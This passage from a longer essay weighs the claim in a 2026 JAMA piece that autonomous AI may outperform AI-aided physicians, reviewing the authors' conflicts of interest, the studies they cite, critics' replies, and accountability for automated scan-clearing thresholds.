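*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, would give software far more than low-risk scans. It argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his colleagues expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they make an exception for radiology because AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed physicians there.

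Three of the four have commercial interests in healthcare or AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes as an online company that treats patients with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. His father Vinod has invested in Curai and was an early backer of OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if he is right, these interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence.

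Their argument against supervision is partly arithmetic. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Clinicians who wrongly overrule 2% of a system's correct answers, as in the joint error table, must catch more than 18% of its mistakes to do more good than harm when it is wrong in 10% of cases. When it is wrong in 1% of cases, they add errors in 1.98% of cases and can remove errors in at most 1%, so supervision increases errors even if they catch every mistake.

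This is a serious objection to the idea that a human check always makes care safer. However, it assumes that clinicians keep overruling good advice at the same rate even as the software improves, but the radiologists using the pulmonary embolism software overruled it less over time. The objection also counts all errors equally, although the one mistake the clinician catches might have been fatal.

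### Simulated cases and real patients

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates describe the main studies behind the essay. The last row of the table comes from Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to a critic.

| What researchers tested | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot | Simulated, in 159 consultations | Appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, against 37% for primary care physicians |
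| ChatGPT o3 | 377 complex cases | Right diagnosis first in 60%, against 15.9% for 20 physicians on 302 of the cases |
| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator | 56 difficult cases | Right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians |
| A voice-based program for adjusting insulin | Real, in a randomised trial | Best dose after a median of 15 days, against more than 56 with standard care |
| An online chat that recommended treatment | Real, in 461 visits | Better recommendations than physicians who had access to the AI's |

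The first three rows show how well the software reasons about a case that somebody has already prepared or that an actor is performing. The comparison with physicians can also be unfair, because those in the Microsoft study had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which they would have at work.

The insulin trial measured an outcome that matters to patients, but adjusting insulin suits software unusually well because blood glucose readings soon show whether the dose is working. The study of 461 visits is the closest test of the essay's central claim, since it involved real patients and physicians who could see the AI's advice. But the physicians may not have read that advice, and the study compared recommendations rather than patients' recoveries.

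The essay also leaves out some contrary evidence for a debatable reason. According to epocrates, it dismissed an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That reason is fair in a forecast, since models keep improving, but better models don't make up for how few studies followed real patients.

### The replies

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts that AI will often beat doctors once somebody has collected the facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. He doubts that patients can supply those facts, because they often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when lay people described the case to it than when it received a clinical summary.

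Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the lay people in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's illness. One of them might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the AI about a "bad headache". A real patient would probably have been clearer. This is a good criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that a frightened or confused patient would describe the symptoms well. AMIE got its strong history-taking results with actors, who know what is supposed to be wrong with them.

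Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it can't show what AI alone would do, but it does show why rating a treatment plan is a poor substitute for following up the patient. Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics, and says such tests are scarce because rules are lacking on liability, regulation and payment.

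The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. Yet the framework that the association published in the same week with the Digital Medicine Society leaves room for dividing the work. Its aim, as quoted in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, it calls for physicians to help decide which areas of practice must stay under human oversight. The dispute may therefore be mainly about which tasks to hand over and who chooses them.

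The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the College's August 2026 ethics paper repeats that AI should not replace physicians' judgement. Read literally, this position would rule out even the diabetic eye test, which gives patients in ordinary clinics a result without their having to wait for a specialist.

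Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant who wrote the commentary for Advisory Board, objects that somebody has to answer for the outcome when an algorithm gives a wrong answer with high confidence. She also recalls several intensive care patients whose data looked stable but whom she treated because something felt wrong, and says she was right each time. Her examples would be more persuasive if she had also counted the times her instinct was wrong, but her point about accountability doesn't depend on those examples.

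### Answering for the threshold

When software clears a scan that no clinician reads, the problem of blind acceptance does not arise, and the people who chose the threshold are accountable. They meet the control and epistemic conditions better than a doctor looking at a suggested dose does. A committee that lets software clear 8,000 of every 10,000 scans can learn from past data that about five cancers will be among them. It has time to debate whether that is acceptable and can publish its reasons.

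The committee is also further from the patient. It can tell a woman with a missed cancer why it set the threshold where it did, but it can't explain a judgement about her scan, because nobody looked at it at the time. The patients in the Belgian interviews wanted a physician behind every result, and Emanuel concedes that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. The hospital gains from every reading the committee saves, while patients are harmed by the misses. This gives the committee a conflict of interest, which is a reason to include patients on it.

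Clinicians still face the dilemma in the cases they see, and it may be sharper there. If the software refers the cases where it is least reliable, clinicians have the least reason to trust any advice it gives on them and need the most time to form an independent opinion. The share of time saved will also be smaller than the share of readings saved. If the 2,000 scans left in the earlier illustration take twice as long on average as the 8,000 easy ones, clearing 80% of the scans saves only two thirds of the time.

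Dividing cases this way could improve or weaken doctors' skills. A radiologist who reads those 2,000 scans finds cancer in about one in 36, compared with one in 167 before, so she gets more practice recognising it. But she sees far fewer ordinary scans, and trainees lose the easy cases they would have started with. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors would then have to judge the kinds of cases they had stopped seeing.

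Hospitals could preserve some of that practice by mixing a random sample of cleared scans into the radiologists' normal work. A 5% sample of the 8,000 would require 400 readings. But the sample would be almost useless for checking the threshold, since it would contain on average one cancer for every 40,000 scans the programme took. The programme would learn about most of its misses when women later developed symptoms, which is why the MASAI researchers had to wait two years for their main result.
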